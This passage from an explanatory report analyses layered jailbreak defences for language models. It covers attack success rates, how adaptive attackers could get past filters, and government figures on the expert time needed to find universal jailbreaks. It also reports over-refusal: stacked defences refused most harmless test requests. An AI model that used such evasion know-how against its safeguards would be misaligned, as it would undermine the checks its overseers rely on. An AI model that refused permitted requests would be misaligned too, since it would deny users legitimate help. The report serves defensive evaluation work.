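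Multiplying the ASRs measured against the six weaker defences overestimates how well they work together. It predicts a combined ASR of about 14%, compared with the observed 57%, because it counts the model's own refusals once for every layer. Starting from the undefended rate, as in the BAP calculation, gives a closer estimate of about 64%. The combined reduction is small because most of these defences barely reduced the attack's success individually.

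Alotaibi and Ahmed make their own prediction by counting the requests on which all six defences failed when attacked separately. This gives 47%, ten points below the observed rate. They attribute such gaps to interactions between the layers. But their attack is partly random, so requiring it to succeed in several separate runs lowers the count even if the defences do nothing. On the undefended model, the attack succeeded 74% of the time, yet the share of requests on which two separate runs would both succeed is only

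0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%.

This is roughly the prediction they get for pairs of defences that hardly block anything, so much of the gap probably comes from the counting method.

Their evidence that the defences interact is better for harmless requests. The full stack refused 83 out of 100, including 23 that no single defence had refused. The safety prompt and SmoothLLM both change how the model produces its answer, and together they apparently caused refusals that neither caused alone. A developer who tested each defence separately would miss these refusals.

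### Can better-chosen layers avoid the refusals?

Luo and Han's *CASCADE* study, from September 2026, suggests that several defences can add up. It also concerns text models. Luo and Han compared three types of defence (filters on requests, changes to the prompt, and filters on answers), first within each type and then across types. They dropped the combinations that harmed ordinary answers most before testing how well the rest stopped attacks.

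They tested the combinations against five attacks and allowed between 5 and 80 attempts per request, depending on the type of attack. The table shows some of the results:

| Defences | Average fall in ASR (%) | Change in answer quality (%) | Added delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 18.1 | −6.7 | −0.51 |
| Two request filters, chosen for low memory use | 86.7 | −9.6 | −0.02 |
| Two request filters and two answer filters | 94.6 | −7.8 | +0.48 |
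| Two request filters, a safety prompt and three answer filters | 97.4 | −9.2 | +2.16 |

Answer quality here means how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The larger combinations lowered quality only slightly more than the safety prompt alone did, and they stopped far more attacks.

The three combinations of filters also worked on two small commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they cut the ASR by 85% to 100%. The combinations wrongly refused 1.2% to 8.0% of 250 harmless requests that sound risky, compared with none when the models had no added defence. This is a real drawback, but the rate is much lower than with Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack. The studies used different models and requests, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the choice of defences.

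Adding more filters of the same kind soon made little difference. Three answer filters cut the ASR by 86.7% and four cut it by 87.6%. Request filters and answer filters can also miss the same attacks. Against one attack that disguises the harmful request, Vicuna's ASR was 19% with the two request filters and 56% with the two answer filters. If the two pairs failed independently, the ASR with all four filters would be about 11%, but it was 20%.

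Adding a safety prompt to those four filters brought the rate down to 9%, although the same prompt alone had only cut it from 100% to 96%. Perhaps the prompt made the model's answers easier for the answer filters to catch. The drop could also be partly chance, since the defences can't have caused some of the smaller differences in this study. Against another attack, for example, the ASR was 0% with the request filters alone but 3% with answer filters added, even though an extra filter can't let an attack through.

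Luo and Han chose attacks because they worked on undefended models, and didn't adapt them to the combined defences. Their results are good evidence that layered defences stop known attacks with tolerable drawbacks. An attacker who adapted to the filters would probably do better, as the guard model's rise from 3% to 19% suggests.

### How much expert time do better safeguards buy?

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published some of the few figures on this. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

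Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The time varied between companies and types of request. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Davies credits the improvement to companies' dedicated work on a subset of harmful requests. More capable models were generally not much harder to jailbreak.

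If attempts were independent, a 40-fold increase in effort would mean that the safeguards blocked 97.5% of the attempts that used to work. Five independent defences that each doubled the effort would increase it 32-fold, so weak layers could in principle add up to a similar increase. However, the institute tested whole systems, and its figures don't show how much of the increase came from added layers and how much from better safety training.

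Seven hours won't stop a determined expert. But a test that measured only whether the institute's experts could eventually break each model would have given the same result before and after the improvement.
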